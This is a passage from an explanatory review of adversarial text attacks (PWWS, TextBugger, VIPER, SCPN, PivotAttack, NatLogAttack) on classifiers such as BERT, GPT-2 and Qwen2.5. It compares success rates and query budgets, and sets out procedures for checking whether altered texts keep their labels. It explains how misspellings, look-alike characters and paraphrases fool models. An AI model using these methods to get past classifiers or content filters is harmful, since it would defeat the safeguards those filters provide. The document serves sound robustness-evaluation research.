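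The retrained classifiers improved, but the experiment used the same templates in training and testing. As Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore does not show how the classifiers would handle other sentence structures. SCPN still broke nearly a third of the SST sentences, even though the retrained classifier had been trained on the same templates.

The defence did not work when Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, tried it on pretrained models. They trained five classifiers with SCPN's texts added, and all five became less accurate on ordinary SST-2 sentences:

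| Classifier | Original training data | With SCPN texts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| BERT-large | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.7% | 49.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 94.9% | 93.5% |

The collapse of RoBERTa-large is probably due to a chance failure in training. Its accuracy was also exactly 49.91% after training on texts from a different attack, as would happen if it gave every sentence the same label both times. The other four models lost about one to two points.

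Accuracy on SCPN's own texts fell for four of the five classifiers and barely changed for DeBERTa, rising from 74.8% to 75.0%.

Wrong labels may be the main reason. Kassem and Saad had three annotators check 33 of the SCPN texts from SST-2, and only 51.5% had kept their sentiment. The sample is tiny, but if it is roughly typical, a large share of the added texts had the wrong label. An LSTM trained on a few thousand sentences may still gain from seeing more sentence structures. A pretrained model has already seen most of them, so it has less to gain and the wrong labels do more harm. Anyone training on SCPN's output should first have people check a sample of the labels.

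## Running all four attacks on the same classifier

If one attack fools an LSTM more often than another fools BERT, the LSTM may just be easier to fool. Yang and Liu avoided this problem by running all four attacks on the same model, GPT-2 medium with a trained prefix. They used the OpenAttack toolkit with its default settings, and on SNLI they let the attacks edit only the hypothesis.

For a film review, the model's input is the review followed by the question "is this review negative or positive?". Yang and Liu illustrate the attacks with the negative review "It's just filler". Putting spaces into "filler" changes the prediction to positive, and so does replacing "just" with "hardly". The review is still readable as a complaint with the spaces added, but "It's hardly filler" is praise, so the positive prediction is correct even though a test would count it as an error. WordNet lists "just"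 and "hardly" as synonyms because both can mean "a moment ago", as in "they had just sat down".

These are the results without any of the defences that Yang and Liu propose. The success rates come from the conversion formula given earlier.

| Attack | Accuracy, SST-2 | Success, SST-2 | Accuracy, SNLI | Success, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.48% | – | 72.48% | – |
| PWWS | 16.64% | 82% | 25.51% | 65% |
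| TextBugger | 8.84% | 90% | 32.88% | 55% |
| VIPER | 1.92% | 98% | 29.69% | 59% |
| SCPN | 31.58% | 66% | 42.46% | 41% |

On SST-2, every attack reduced the model's accuracy to well below the 50% expected from guessing. The model labelled 1,684 of the 1,821 test sentences correctly before the attacks and 35 after VIPER.

VIPER did best on SST-2 and PWWS did best on SNLI, while SCPN came last on both. All four were less successful on SNLI. TextBugger and VIPER, which work mainly by damaging the spelling, lost 36 and 39 points, while PWWS lost 17 and SCPN 25. PWWS and SCPN may have lost less because a synonym or a rewritten clause can change the correct label of a hypothesis, which adds some undeserved successes on SNLI.

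The SNLI rates are also less certain, because the model got 27.5% of the pairs wrong before any attack and the formula assumes that these stay wrong. If an attack accidentally corrected a tenth of them, its true success rate would be about four points higher than in the table. On SST-2, the difference would be less than one point.

### A trained prefix and full fine-tuning

Yang and Liu also fine-tuned all of GPT-2's parameters on SST-2 and repeated the attacks:

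| Attack | Accuracy, prefix | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Success, prefix | Highest possible success, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.64% | 24.77% | 82% | 75% |
| TextBugger | 8.84% | 17.74% | 90% | 82% |
| VIPER | 1.92% | 4.61% | 98% | 95% |
| SCPN | 31.58% | 30.15% | 66% | 70% |

The last column is one minus the accuracy under attack. This would equal the attack's success rate if the fine-tuned model's clean accuracy were 100%. If clean accuracy is lower, the success rate is lower than the column's value.

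The fine-tuned model therefore resisted PWWS, TextBugger and VIPER better than the prefix did. Against SCPN the two were about equal, since a gap of 1.4 points is within sampling error for a test of this size. The attacks ranked in the same order for both models. Using a prefix saves storage but gives up some robustness, though even the fine-tuned model got at least 69% of the sentences wrong under every attack.

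Yang and Liu did not test why fine-tuning helped. Fine-tuning can change how GPT-2 represents rare word pieces, which might help against misspellings. That can't be the whole reason, because it helped almost as much against PWWS, whose substitutes are ordinary words.

### Up to 120 tries for VIPER and ten for SCPN

VIPER ranks first on SST-2 largely because it gets many attempts. In OpenAttack's current code, VIPER replaces each character with probability 0.3, using the accented letters of ECES, and runs the classifier on the result. If the label has changed, the attack returns that text and stops. Otherwise it goes back to the original text and makes new random choices, up to 120 times.

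OpenAttack's version of SCPN generates one paraphrase for each of ten fixed templates, has the classifier label all ten, and returns the first one that changes the label. Yang and Liu may have run an earlier release with other defaults, so the figure of 120 versions for VIPER is likely but not certain.

The earlier calculation for ten paraphrases works for any number of versions. If each of *n* versions independently flips the label with chance *q*, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n:

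| Chance per version | 1 version | 10 versions | 100 versions | 120 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 70.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attack that fails 19 times out of 20 will therefore almost always succeed within 100 tries. By the same formula, VIPER's 98% success rate in 120 tries requires a chance of about 3% per version, while SCPN's 66% in ten tries requires about 10%. On these assumptions, a single SCPN paraphrase was three times as likely to fool GPT-2 as a single VIPER text, although SCPN came last in the table.

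Both of these figures are minimums because some texts are harder to attack than others. If every SNLI pair had a 2.5% chance of flipping per version, VIPER would have succeeded on 95% of them within 120 tries, but it succeeded on 59%. Most of the remaining pairs must have been very hard to flip with this kind of edit, and another hundred tries would probably have added few successes.

The default of 0.3 is also fairly high. At that setting, about 83% of five-letter words and 94% of eight-letter words contain at least one strange character.

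OpenAttack's SCPN differs from the original in ways that could raise its success rate. It omits both filters that Iyyer and colleagues used to remove bad paraphrases. It drops any piece of the input missing from its vocabulary, so a sentence can lose a word before paraphrasing starts. Its output is limited to 40 word pieces, enough for most SST-2 sentences but not for a full review. One of the ten templates produces a question and another a bare noun phrase, and neither form suits a hypothesis that is supposed to be true or false.

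PWWS and TextBugger each build up a single altered text, while VIPER can make repeated random tries. To compare VIPER with them, a tester could plot VIPER's success rate after one, ten and 100 versions. The rate after one version applies to someone who posts an altered review without being able to test it first, and the rate after 100 applies to an attacker who can keep checking the classifier's answer.

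### The same toolkit on BERT

Zeng and colleagues ran the toolkit's attacks on BERT, again using the default settings. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 to 90.3% accuracy and allowed up to 500 queries per sentence. The similarity scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, and a program counted the grammatical errors.

| Attack | Success | Queries | Similarity | Grammatical errors | Seconds per sentence |
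|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 78% | 124.8 | 0.84 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| SCPN | 68% | 11.0 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| VIPER | 27% | 3.0 | 0.22 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| TextBugger | 25% | 150.0 | 0.61 | 7.1 | 8.5 |

VIPER and TextBugger, the strongest attacks on GPT-2, are the weakest here. VIPER's success rate was 71 points lower than on GPT-2 and TextBugger's was 65 points lower, while the rates for PWWS and SCPN stayed within four points of their GPT-2 results.

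The number of tries probably explains much of the difference for VIPER. It failed on 73% of the sentences, and if it had tried 120 versions of each of those, it would have averaged at least 88 queries, but it averaged three. An attack that adds the same fixed words to every text averaged two queries in this test, presumably one for the original and one for the altered text, so VIPER probably made only two versions of each sentence. An attack that succeeds 27% of the time in two tries could easily reach 98% in 120, even if BERT and GPT-2 were equally vulnerable.

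BERT's tokenizer may have helped too. The uncased version of BERT strips accents before splitting text into tokens, which would undo most of the changes that ECES makes. Zeng and colleagues do not say whether they attacked that version.

TextBugger's low rate of 25% is harder to explain. In Asthana and colleagues' test, with the same query limit, OpenAttack's version succeeded on 65% of SST-2 sentences. Zeng and colleagues write that they confirmed their implementations were correct by comparing results with those in the original papers. But Li and colleagues had reported at least 80% on similar sentences, though with older classifiers. The 25% therefore looks like an outlier and is not enough to conclude that BERT resists misspellings.

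It is also unclear which version of TextBugger Yang and Liu ran. They call it gradient-based, but OpenAttack currently uses the score-based version by default.

### No single limit suits all four attacks

Giving every attack the same limits would seem to make the comparison fair, but default settings can mean a tight limit for one attack and none for another, even within one toolkit. OpenAttack's documentation lists no limit on similarity or on the share of words changed for any of the four attacks. In the same toolkit, TextFooler has to reach a similarity of 0.5 by default, and DeepWordBug can change at most five words.

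A similarity threshold of 0.8 for all four attacks would reject nearly all of VIPER's output and accept many PWWS texts, including some in which the synonym reverses the opinion. VIPER's texts had an average similarity of only 0.22 to the originals, although readers in Eger and colleagues' study could copy out ECES text about as well as unaltered text. Strange characters evidently disrupt the sentence encoder as well as the victim classifier.

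A limit on the share of words changed has the same weakness. VIPER alters most words slightly, while PWWS can ruin a review by replacing one word. In Zeng and colleagues' test, PWWS changed 20% of the words on average. That is more than twice the 8.5% that Zang and colleagues found for successful attacks on the same task under a 25% limit. Zeng and colleagues do not calculate the share for SCPN because it rewrites the whole sentence.

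Automatic measures of fluency do not solve this either. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily and is taken as a sign of fluency. VIPER had the best score of the four, 347 compared with 613 for PWWS, although its texts had by far the most grammatical errors. This is probably because GPT-2 splits an accented letter into bytes, and the first byte makes the next one easy to predict. These easy predictions would lower the average that perplexity is based on, even though the text looks worse to a reader.

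### Eight attacks with 100 queries each

The number of queries is easier to equalise. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave eight attacks the same limit of 100 queries per text in *PivotAttack*. All eight replace words and use only the classifier's label, so none is PWWS, TextBugger, VIPER or SCPN. The results are still useful because they cover both sentiment and inference with one type of victim, BERT.

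Their own attack, PivotAttack, looks for a small set of words that holds the prediction in place. It keeps a set *S* intact, replaces other words at random with an "unknown" token, and checks how often the label stays the same:

p_S = E[1(f(x) = f(z))]

Here *x* is the original text, *z* is a randomly masked version that still contains every word in *S*, and the expression in brackets is 1 when the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. The attack starts with *S* empty and adds the most useful word each time, until its estimate of p_S is at least 0.85. It then replaces the words in *S* with near neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors. In the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", both "great" and "character" were needed to preserve the label, because "great" alone was not enough.

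The search can use up to 80 of the 100 queries, so its estimates are rough. It also contributes less than the design suggests. When Liang and colleagues chose the set at random, the attack's success rate against an LSTM fell only from 50.6% to 46.0% on film-review sentences and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews.

The inference tests used SNLI and MNLI, a dataset with the same three labels but more varied texts. MNLI has a "matched" test set, which comes from the same kinds of text as the training data, and a "mismatched" one, which does not. These are the success rates against BERT:

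| Dataset | Clean accuracy | PivotAttack | Other seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.6% | 30.6% | 17.8% to 27.2% |
| SNLI | 89.1% | 25.8% | 22.1% to 25.5% |
| MNLI, matched | 85.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% to 46.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 82.2% | 54.8% | 44.1% to 54.0% |

The rates on SST-2 and SNLI are much lower than those of PWWS in most tests, as expected for attacks that have no access to probabilities, are limited to few queries and usually change only 6% to 9% of the words. BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 is suspiciously high, since it was 90% to 93% in other tests. Liang and colleagues drew their test sentences at random from the corpus, so some may have been in BERT's training data.

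They also attacked Qwen2.5, a newer language model with 1.5 billion parameters. PivotAttack succeeded on 52.6% of SST-2 sentences when the model was prompted without fine-tuning, but on 29.6% after fine-tuning with a small number of added parameters. The fine-tuned model was about as vulnerable as BERT.

A limit of 100 queries would affect the four attacks differently. SCPN needs only 11 queries, so it would be unaffected, while VIPER would lose about 20 of its 120 tries. PWWS averaged 125 queries on SST-2 in OpenAttack, so the limit would cut many of its attacks short there. On an eight-word SNLI hypothesis, PWWS should need only about 40 queries and would usually finish. Liang and colleagues repeat some of their tests with limits from 50 to 500 queries, which is more informative than using any single limit.

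### Why SNLI was harder to attack

GPT-2's accuracy fell by an average of 78 points on SST-2 across the four attacks, but only 40 on SNLI. Yang and Liu did not test any explanation for the difference, so the explanation below is partly arithmetic and partly conjecture.

Lower clean accuracy explains some of the gap, because an attack cannot flip answers that are already wrong. If GPT-2 had started from 92.48% on SNLI too and the success rates had stayed the same, the average fall would have been 51 points instead of 40, so lower accuracy accounts for 11 of the 38 points. The remaining 27 reflect lower success rates, and there is no obvious reason why a less accurate model should be harder to fool. Across the three inference test sets that Liang and colleagues used, BERT was both least accurate and easiest to fool on the mismatched part of MNLI.

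The three labels are not a good explanation either, because MNLI also has three and all eight attacks succeeded more often on it than on SST-2. Even on SNLI, five of the eight succeeded more often than on SST-2. So inference classifiers are not generally harder to attack than sentiment classifiers, at least by replacing words.

Hypothesis length is a more plausible explanation for some attacks than for others. A typical hypothesis has about eight words, compared with 17 in an SST-2 sentence, so PWWS and TextBugger have about half as many places to edit. Length should matter less for VIPER, which damages a similar share of the words in any text and gets 120 tries either way, yet VIPER's success rate fell the most. Liang and colleagues' data aren't enough to tell whether length is the cause. They give average lengths of 20 words for SNLI and 11 for MNLI, but the first figure probably counts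 both sentences and the second only the hypothesis. They also don't specify which sentence their attacks edited.

That leaves the premise, which the attacks on GPT-2 could not change. If the hypothesis is too damaged to use, the model still has an intact premise and may give the same default answer, such as "neutral", for each version. Every pair whose correct label is "neutral" would then survive, however many versions VIPER tried. Since the labels are balanced, accuracy would settle near one third. Accuracy was 29.7% under VIPER and 32.9% under TextBugger, which fits this explanation, though others could produce similar numbers. If a tester counts the surviving pairs for each label and finds that most share one label, the model is probably giving a default answer.

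There is some indirect evidence that the premise matters. PWWS succeeded far less often against BERT on SNLI when Zang and colleagues protected the premise than when Zhu and colleagues did not, though the two tests also differed in other ways. A cleaner experiment would run the same attack on the same classifier with and without the premise protected.

### What to report from such a test

A reader needs the following details to interpret a success rate or compare it with another:

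- **The victim.** Give the exact model, including whether it is cased or uncased, how it was adapted to the task, and its clean accuracy on the same test inputs.
- **The attack.** Give the toolkit, its release number and every setting, even if all of them are defaults. For TextBugger, specify the gradient or score version.
- **The tries.** For VIPER and SCPN, give the number of versions per input and say whether one success was enough. Report the success rate for a single version as well.
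- **The queries.** Give the limit and the average, and say whether the average includes failed attacks.
- **The limits on edits.** Give any limit on the words changed or on similarity, and say whether an edit that breaks it ends the attack or is only skipped.
- **The inputs.** Give the number of texts and say whether the attack also altered those that the classifier already got wrong. For NLI, name the sentence that the attack could edit and give the results for each original label.

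Yang and Liu's VIPER result on SST-2 would then read roughly like this: GPT-2 medium with a trained prefix, 92.48% clean accuracy on 1,821 sentences, letters replaced with accented ones at p = 0.3, up to 120 versions of each sentence tried with the first success kept, and 1.92% accuracy under attack. The release number and the success rate for a single version are still missing, so readers can't tell how much of the 98% came from the accents and how much from the repeated tries.

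## Checking that the altered text keeps its label

A changed prediction is an error only if the old label is still correct. In one example from Asthana and colleagues, an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in the sentence "the acting is amateurish". The classifier correctly changed its answer from negative to positive, but the test recorded a successful attack.

If the classifier was right before the attack, there are four possible outcomes:

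| | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label stays the same | An error, which the test counts | No error |
| Correct label changes | Usually no error, but the test counts one | An error, which the test misses |

The raw success rate counts every case in the "prediction changes" column. To find the valid success rate, a tester has to know each altered text's correct label, and the automatic methods used instead of asking people make systematic mistakes.

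### What the automatic checks miss

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, list four requirements a tester may set for an altered text: it should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, differ in few characters and not look tampered with. None of these is the same as keeping the label. If a classifier's task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In sentiment analysis, it is more common for the meaning to change while the label stays the same, as when "a great film" becomes "a pleasant film", which is still positive.

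Most toolkits measure similarity with a sentence encoder, but changing one word may hardly affect the score. BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacement words, requires a similarity of at least 0.936, but Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reported in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that crowd workers accepted only 3% of its replacements as preserving the meaning. BERT proposes words that fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

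TextFooler's code compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so many small changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues changed the code to compare each version with the original, keeping the same threshold, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on AG's News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

A limit on the number of changed words is also a poor check that the text keeps its label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 readers and found no correlation between the share of words altered and how often readers gave the correct label.

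Grammar checkers miss many errors that people notice. Readers in that survey said the attacks had introduced errors into 40.6% of the texts, while the rule-based checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report how often readers saw errors when they were shown an altered text alone, but those figures look reversed. The attacks with the fewest and the most errors by that measure traded places when readers could also see the original. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so a mix-up of "yes" and "no" would explain this.

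The checks fail in different ways for each of the four attacks:

| Attack | Sentence-similarity limit | Grammar or spelling check | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Can pass one swap that reverses the opinion | Passes a grammatical synonym for the wrong sense | May stay the same although the sentence has become nonsense |
| TextBugger | Can pass a near word with a different meaning | Rejects readable misspellings but passes "moon" for "moron" | May reflect a guess at the intended word |
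| VIPER | Rejects text that people can read | Rejects nearly everything | Depend on how much effort readers make |
| SCPN | Can pass a sentence that has lost its "not" | Passes a fluent sentence with a new meaning | Do not reveal a lost detail unless it affects the label |

### Stricter limits and lower success rates

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and wrote that it preserves meaning, grammar and the labels people give. Morris and colleagues tested the first two claims on film and Yelp reviews. They asked people to rate whether the changes had preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the 4 they required. In one text, it changed praise for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

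The wording of the question matters. Earlier studies asked whether the two texts were similar, and people may say yes whenever only a few words differ.

Morris and colleagues then looked for limits that matched human judgement. They raised the minimum similarity between the vectors of the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum sentence similarity at 0.98, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. With these limits, TextFooler rarely succeeded against BERT:

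| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The average rating for meaning rose to about 4 on the three review datasets. People did not rate the SNLI and MNLI texts, so there is no evidence that limits chosen on reviews also preserve the labels of inference texts.

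The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in the attack success rate. Without it, the rate on MR went back up to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar check.

A strict limit removes good substitutes as well as bad ones, and Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some swaps that scored well below these thresholds. A review can also change in meaning without changing from positive to negative. The table therefore doesn't show that about nine in ten of TextFooler's original successes were invalid.

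PWWS responds in the same way as TextFooler, which is not one of the four attacks. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.5, a fairly loose limit, PWWS's success rate against BERT fell from 92% to 33% on Yelp and from 65% to 16% on AG's News. Most of its success on these datasets evidently came from substitutes that even a loose check rejects.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

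Hauser and colleagues also estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful synonym attacks do not preserve meaning, the highest estimate in this literature. They showed crowd workers 100 replacements from each of four attacks, including PWWS, with a few words of context. The workers rated on a seven-point scale whether each replacement kept the meaning, and a replacement passed if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). Only 13% of PWWS's replacements passed. When workers saw no context, 21% passed, which fits the earlier finding that PWWS often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

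They then assumed that an altered text is valid only if every replacement in it is acceptable. If *q* is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change *i* words, the share of valid attacks is about

Σ_i p(i) × q^i

When *q* is 13%, a text with one replacement is valid 13% of the time, a text with two is valid 1.7% of the time, and a text with three 0.2%. Averaged over the number of words PWWS changed, the estimated share of valid texts was slightly under 4%.

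The formula treats the replacements as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, because people are less likely to accept several changes together. But acceptable replacements may cluster in the same texts, in which case more texts would pass than the formula predicts.

More importantly, this is a much stricter test than asking whether the label is preserved. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about the label directly, and 74.8% of PWWS's texts still got the right label, compared with 88.8% of unaltered texts. The ratio of these figures suggests that PWWS preserved the label about 84% of the time. When crowd workers labelled SST-2 sentences for Zang and colleagues, the figures were 66.5% for PWWS's texts and 90% for unaltered ones, a ratio of about 74%.

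The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues had the most participants of these reader studies. It tested nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers, but PWWS was the only one of the four attacks compared here that it included. No text was longer than 50 words. The researchers also chose altered texts evenly across different shares of changed words, so lightly and heavily altered texts were equally common, which may not be true of an ordinary PWWS run.

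Their readers thought 65.5% of the PWWS texts were computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. They also rated the PWWS texts less clear than those from the other eight attacks.

So most PWWS texts are poor paraphrases, but most still express the original sentiment, which matters more for testing a sentiment classifier. But a text that has become nonsense is weak evidence about the classifier, even if readers can guess its label from the remaining words.

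### Readers' labels for misspellings and look-alikes

*TCAB*, a large collection of attacks by Asthana and colleagues, includes two of the four attacks, TextBugger and VIPER. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts. Of the sentiment texts, 51% kept their label, compared with 81% of the abusive comments. An insult often stays recognizable after changes that could easily make a mild opinion unclear.

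VIPER's texts kept their label 54% of the time on SST-2 and only 35% on IMDB. This is surprising, since readers in the original VIPER study could restore almost all of the text. One possible reason is that those readers had to write out the original sentence, while the TCAB workers only had to give a rating. The workers earned 20 cents per IMDB review, at a rate meant to be at least $15 an hour. That allows 48 seconds for a review averaging 231 words, which is barely enough time to read clean text, let alone text full of strange characters.

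As with TextBugger, neutral ratings counted as lost labels, so a careful reader would probably recover the sentiment more than 54% of the time. The 54% may be closer to the rate for someone skimming a page.

### Filtering attacks through human annotators

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, took a different approach and threw out the doubtful texts. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers five tasks from GLUE, including SST-2 and MNLI. They ran TextBugger, SCPN and other automatic attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and then filtered the successful texts in three steps:

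1. They kept only texts that fooled all three.
2. They dropped texts from word-level attacks if more than 15% of the words had changed. For sentence-level attacks such as SCPN, they kept the texts most similar to the originals.
3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining text. At least four had to agree, and the majority label had to match the original.

The workers first had to get at least 85% of a set of ordinary examples right. The benchmark also includes human-written examples and texts with distracting additions, which did not go through this process.

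*Adversarial GLUE* discarded about 90% of the automatic attacks' texts. The share was 90.0% on SST-2 and 87.1% on MNLI for TextBugger, and 89.5% and 92.3% for SCPN. According to the paper's appendix, most of these were discarded before any annotator saw them. Of every 100 successful TextBugger texts on SST-2, about 65 failed to fool the other models, 22 had too many changed words, and annotators rejected only three. This breakdown does not support Wang and colleagues' statement that around 90% of the texts either changed the meaning or misled annotators too.

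A fairer measure of validity is the share of texts shown to people that passed. It can be calculated from the same breakdown, which leaves out SCPN. SememePSO, Zang and colleagues' attack, takes substitutes from HowNet.

| Attack | Passed by annotators, SST-2 | Passed by annotators, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 78% | 65% |
| TextFooler | 37% | 22% |
| SememePSO | 35% | 23% |

Misspellings preserved the label far more often than word substitutions did, and all three attacks preserved it less often on inference. These shares may be too low for attacks in general, because each text had to fool three models. If an edit changes the correct label, good classifiers should all change their predictions, so this requirement favours texts whose correct label has changed.

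Annotators also agreed less about SCPN's texts than about TextBugger's. Wang and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement before filtering. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On SST-2 it was 0.50 for TextBugger and 0.29 for SCPN, and on MNLI it was 0.53 and 0.24.

The surviving texts were hard for every model in the study. ELECTRA, a pretrained model related to BERT, averaged 93.16 on ordinary GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. The lower score does not mean that an attack succeeds against ELECTRA more than half the time, because the automatic part of the benchmark contains only texts that had already fooled other models, and the average includes the human-written examples, on which ELECTRA often did even worse.

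### Why inference needs its own check

As the PWWS examples showed, replacing a word in the hypothesis with a narrower one can break an entailment that a broader one would keep. A similarity threshold can't distinguish these two kinds of replacement, because the similarity score between "dog" and "animal" is the same whichever word replaces the other.

The safe direction also depends on the context. After "all" or "not", the narrower word is the safe one. For example, "all the kids run" implies "all the boys run".

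*NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) builds an attack around such rules, which logicians call natural logic. The attack changes only the hypothesis and uses a parser to determine which direction applies to each word. For an entailment pair, the new hypothesis has to follow from the old one, so the premise entails it too. For a contradiction pair, the old hypothesis has to follow from the new one, so the premise still contradicts the new hypothesis.

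NatLogAttack also uses the contradiction rule for neutral pairs, where it can change the label. For example, the premise "The woman has no dog" is neutral towards the hypothesis "The woman has a pet". The rule allows the hypothesis to be replaced with "The woman has a dog", because this implies that she has a pet, but the new hypothesis contradicts the premise. Human checks are therefore necessary even for an attack based on logic.

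The paper's examples show how earlier attacks go wrong. The premise "Betty lives in Berlin" entails the hypothesis "Betty lives in Germany". PWWS changed the hypothesis to "Betty animation in Germany", and TextFooler changed "lives" to "dies". NatLogAttack replaced "Germany" with "Federal Republic of Germany", which keeps the entailment.

Zheng and Zhu had at least three crowd workers label each successful text. They counted a success only if the majority gave the label that the text was supposed to have:

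| Attack | SNLI, BERT | SNLI, RoBERTa | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 29.9% | 35.5% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| TextFooler | 34.5% | 30.0% | 37.3% | 34.0% |
| NatLogAttack | 35.7% | 36.5% | 39.7% | 39.7% |

NatLogAttack had the highest rate in every column, but it led the next best attack on SNLI by only about one point. Its lead in efficiency was clearer. It needed 43 queries per success against BERT on SNLI, while PWWS needed 176. The comparison is not quite even, because the earlier attacks could also edit the premise.

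Zheng and Zhu do not give raw success rates. In the test by Zhu, Zhao and Wu described earlier, TextAttack's PWWS succeeded on 98.4% of SNLI pairs against BERT. If its raw rate was similar in Zheng and Zhu's test, only about three in ten of its successes kept the correct label, a far smaller share than on sentiment.

NatLogAttack can also alter a text so that its correct label changes, then check whether the classifier's prediction changes too. This finds errors that an ordinary test misses, where the prediction should change but doesn't. For example, given the premise that a woman is wearing a nice big hat, the claim that she is wearing a nice straw hat is neutral, but RoBERTa still predicted entailment. Attacks that changed the correct label from entailment to neutral had a human-checked success rate of 56.8% against RoBERTa on SNLI and needed fewer than three queries on average.

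### Whether BERT is robust after all

Hauser and colleagues conclude from the human ratings and a defence they tested that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests. PWWS tends to insert rare words. On Yelp, its typical replacement appeared 13 times in the training data, compared with 5,715 for the typical original word. They therefore trained BERT on texts with random word swaps. To classify a text, they made eight versions with 40% of the words (apart from very common ones) swapped at random and added up the outputs. Together with the limit on word similarity, this reduced PWWS's success rate to about 2.5% on both datasets.

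That result applies only to an attacker who does not know about the random versions. Hauser and colleagues did not test an attack on the whole system, although they expect such an attack would be difficult.

Their argument is convincing for synonym attacks on sentiment and topic classifiers, where the published success rates are much too high, but weaker as a general claim about BERT. Morris and colleagues still found acceptable altered texts that fooled BERT for 5% to 14% of reviews, and a stronger search or a better source of synonyms might find more. They also say it is still unknown how robust BERT is to paraphrases that really preserve meaning.

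The argument doesn't cover misspellings either. On the AdvGLUE texts from TextBugger, which annotators had approved, the large version of BERT scored 32% and ELECTRA 45%, averaged over the five tasks. These texts were selected because they were hard, but the classifiers' wrong answers to them were real errors.

Critics also disagree with attack designers about whether a text has to look natural. Dyrmishi and colleagues say it must, and they left out character-level attacks because readers easily spot them and spell-checkers can often undo them. That requirement makes sense for fake news, which has to be believable, but less sense for an insult, which works as long as the target can read it. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about pirated documents, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and do not care. Misspelt and look-alike text can therefore be a valid attack even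 when it looks unnatural.

### From a raw to a valid success rate

The correction is the same multiplication as for SCPN earlier:

**valid success rate = raw success rate × share of successful texts that keep their label**

In the test by Asthana and colleagues, VIPER succeeded on 63% of the SST-2 sentences that the models had labelled correctly. In a sample of those successes, 54% of the altered texts kept their label, so the valid success rate is 0.63 × 0.54, or 34%.

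The three models averaged 92.3% accuracy on clean text, or 923 correct predictions per 1,000 sentences. VIPER flips 581 of those predictions, which lowers raw accuracy to 34.2%. Only 314 of the 581 flips are valid, and if we count just those, accuracy is 60.9%.

This estimate has a wide margin of error because workers rated at most 90 texts for VIPER on SST-2. The share of texts that kept their label could plausibly be from 44% to 64%, so the valid success rate could be from about 28% to 41%.

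This calculation also attributes every disagreement about the label to VIPER, even when the original sentence was unclear. If workers had given the original label to 90% of the unaltered sentences, as in Zang and colleagues' study, VIPER would have preserved about 60% of the labels (0.54 / 0.90), and the valid success rate would be 38%.

Even a perfectly measured correction may understate how vulnerable the classifier is, because an attack stops at the first text that changes the prediction. If people reject that text, another version might have fooled the classifier without changing the label, but the attack did not search for it. Limits applied during the search, like those of Morris and colleagues, avoid this problem because the attack rejects a bad edit and keeps searching.

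### A checking procedure

1. Before the attack, set limits that suit its edits. For PWWS, require a minimum similarity between the old and new word. For TextBugger, reject misspellings that form another word. For VIPER, use accented letters and leave digits alone. For SCPN, use both of the original filters and reject outputs that add or lose a negation.
2. Make the program compare every version with the original text. For NLI, protect the premise and calculate similarity on the hypothesis alone.
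3. Draw a random sample from the successful texts for each attack and dataset. With 200 texts the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points. For NLI, sample each original label separately.
4. Mix in unaltered texts as a control, but never show the same person both versions of a text.
5. Have at least three people label each text without seeing the original or the classifier's prediction. Let them answer "cannot tell", give them enough time to read damaged text, and report those answers separately.
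6. Compare the majority label with the original one, and report how often the annotators agreed.
7. If the test is supposed to use paraphrases, show other people both versions with the changes highlighted and ask whether the meaning is the same. Do not ask whether the texts are similar.
8. Report the raw success rate, the share of labels kept, the share kept in the control group and the valid success rate with its margin of error.
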